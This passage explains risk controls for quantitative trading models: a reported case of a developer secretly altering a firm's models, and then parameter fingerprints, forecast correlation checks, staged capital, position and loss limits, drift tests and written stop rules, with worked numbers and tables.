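The second case involves Two Sigma, a large quantitative investment firm in New York. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a developer named Jian Wu secretly altered at least 14 of the firm's models between November 2021 and August 2023. The models were supposed to make their own forecasts, but after the changes they effectively copied those of other Two Sigma models. As a result, the firm traded in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, which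 cost certain clients at least $165 million.

Wu also faces criminal charges. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu changed the models' parameters after the firm had approved them and tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. The firm paid Wu about $23 million for a year in which the models seemed to be doing well. These are allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them in September 2025.

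The SEC also took action against Two Sigma itself. It found that employees had recognized weaknesses in some of the models by March 2019, but that the firm didn't address them until August 2023. Two Sigma repaid clients the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

Anyone who inspected the approved version of one of these models would have been explaining a model the firm no longer used. Inspecting the altered version by itself might not have revealed the problem either, which was that its forecasts resembled those of a model the firm already trusted. Suppose two models each make bets whose yearly profit has a standard deviation of $10 million. If the bets are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $14 million, but if one model copies the other, it is $20 million. The firm then takes 41% more risk than it planned and gets no new information.

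Two easy checks would probably have alerted the firm. It could store a fingerprint of each approved model's parameters, such as a hash, and have a program compare it with the running model every morning. It could also track the correlation between its models' forecasts. The first check fails if the developer can edit the stored fingerprint, so somebody else has to control it.

### Starting with a small amount of money

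A firm can trade on a model it only partly understands if its protection against losses doesn't depend on its explanation of the model being right. In the examples that follow, a firm wants to put $100 million into a strategy it expects to earn $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $10 million.

If the firm starts with $5 million, it gives up about $9.5 million of expected profit in the first year, which is a lot if the model is good. In return, it finds out with little money at risk whether the live system does what the research version did. A position with the wrong sign, a late data feed or trading costs twice as high as expected will often show up within weeks, because every order provides a measurement.

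Starting with a small amount of money reveals little about whether the strategy works, because a year of returns is too short a record to rule out luck. It also can't show how the market will react to large orders. By a common rule of thumb, the price impact per dollar traded grows with the square root of the order's size, so an order 20 times as large has about 4.5 times the impact per dollar. Adding the money in several steps and measuring trading costs again at each step is therefore safer.

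### Limits on positions and losses

Position limits cap how much the firm can hold in one stock, in one industry and in total. They would have stopped the optimiser from building the $10 million pair of positions in A and B, whatever calculation produced them. But they also shrink the best trades, and they don't control a risk spread thinly over hundreds of small positions, like the risk the funds had in August 2007, unless the firm also limits its total borrowing and its exposure to common patterns such as cheapness.

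Under a loss limit, the firm stops trading a strategy after losing a set amount. The firm can apply the limit without a theory of what went wrong, whereas the trader who edits a coefficient by hand in a pandemic needs one. But the limit will sometimes stop a good strategy and let a bad one continue. The table shows the chance that the example strategy hits a limit, measured from its starting capital, if daily returns are independent and normally distributed.

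| True Sharpe ratio | 10% limit, within 1 year | 10% limit, within 5 years | 20% limit, within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as expected) | 9% | 13% | 2% |
| 0 (worthless) | 32% | 65% | 37% |
| −1 (losing steadily) | 67% | 99% | 96% |

The limit works well against a strategy that loses steadily, but rather poorly against one that is merely worthless. The firm also can't count on closing its positions at the limit. In the simulated week of August 2007, a fund with 8:1 leverage and a 20% limit would have been down about 14% on Wednesday evening and 24% on Thursday evening. If it had sold everything then, it would have missed Friday's rebound, which would have cut the loss for the week to about 5.5%. But nobody knew on Thursday that the rebound was coming, and lenders might have closed the positions of a fund that held on.

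Loss limits also work less well when every firm has them. Hedgeweek's *Quant funds suffer steepest momentum drawdown since 2023 amid factor rotation* reports that limits on value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, forced some funds to sell. Their sales added to the pressure on prices. A firm can reduce this problem by borrowing less to begin with, so that an ordinary bad week doesn't bring it near the limit.

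### Running simple models alongside

The firm can also run a few simple trading rules on the same data without trading on them, such as a momentum rule and the strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated. This takes little more than some programming and time to review the results. On August 8, 2007, a fund could have seen from those results that a whole style of trading was losing money, not just its own model, which is a reason to look for forced sellers before looking for a bug.

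Over longer periods, comparing the complicated model with a simple rule helps show whether the model adds anything, as it did for the 12,000-feature model. Suppose the model and the rule each have a volatility of 10% and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between their returns then has a volatility of 4.5%. If the model's true advantage over the rule is 3% a year, the difference takes about nine years to reach a t-statistic of 2. A 3% return judged by itself, with 10% volatility, would take 44 years. The comparison can't reveal faults that the rule and the model share, such as an error in the price data they both use.

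### Testing for drift

Drift means that the data or the market no longer matches what the model learned. The easiest test compares recent inputs with those from the training period. It can detect that a vendor has switched from percentages to decimals, or that volatility has reached a level absent from the training data. The main drawback is false alarms. If the firm tests 300 inputs daily and each has a 1% chance of failing when nothing has changed, it will get about three false alarms a day, and people soon stop reading them.

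Testing inputs one at a time also misses unusual combinations. The search by Deza and colleagues kept every input inside its historical range, so a simple range check would have passed them all. A better test is to train a classifier to tell recent days from training days using all the inputs together. If it succeeds on days it hasn't seen, the inputs have changed. A similar technique produced the misleadingly flat insurance plots.

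In the most dangerous kind of drift, the inputs behave as before but the returns that follow them change. For example, stocks might fall as often as before but no longer bounce back. The firm can detect this only from returns, which takes a long time. If a model has an R² of 1%, the correlation between its forecasts and the outcomes is 0.1. To detect with a t-statistic of 2 that this correlation has dropped to zero, the firm needs about 400 independent observations, which is 19 months of daily forecasts or 33 years of monthly ones. Checking the residual between the model and its explanation can warn the firm earlier that the model has started behaving differently, but not that the market has.

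### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who are losing money can nearly always think of a reason to carry on, and sometimes they are right. Peter Brown of Renaissance trusted the computer in 2000 and again in 2007, and only the second decision turned out well. Writing down the conditions for carrying on beforehand stops the person with the most at stake from making them up in the middle of a crisis, though it doesn't make anyone better at telling when carrying on is right.

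"Switch the model off" is too vague, because the firm will still own everything the model bought. For the example strategy, the rules might look like this:

| What happens | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| The running model doesn't match the approved one | Sends no new orders and keeps its positions until someone finds out why |
| An input fails its check | Stops trading the affected stocks |
| The joint drift test fails for five days in a row | Halves all positions within a week |
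| The strategy loses 10% | Halves all positions over three days |
| The strategy loses 20% | Closes everything over a week, and restarts only with a small amount |

The firm can make the first two rules strict, because a false alarm usually means only a few missed trades. The last two can be expensive, as the 2007 simulation showed. Selling over several days moves prices less than selling at once, but leaves the firm exposed for longer. All of the rules cover only the events someone thought of, and few firms in early 2020 had a rule for a negative oil price.

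The firm therefore needs a way to override the rules and a policy for using it. The law firm Katten's *SEC Sues Asset Managers for Using Untested Error Filled Quantitative Investment Models* describes an earlier case in which the regulator faulted investment advisers for not checking that their models worked, before launch and periodically afterwards, and for not defining and recording when managers could depart from the models' trades. One reasonable arrangement is to let a single person cut positions at any time, but to require a written reason and approval from a second person, who doesn't earn a bonus from the strategy, before anyone can keep trading past a limit.
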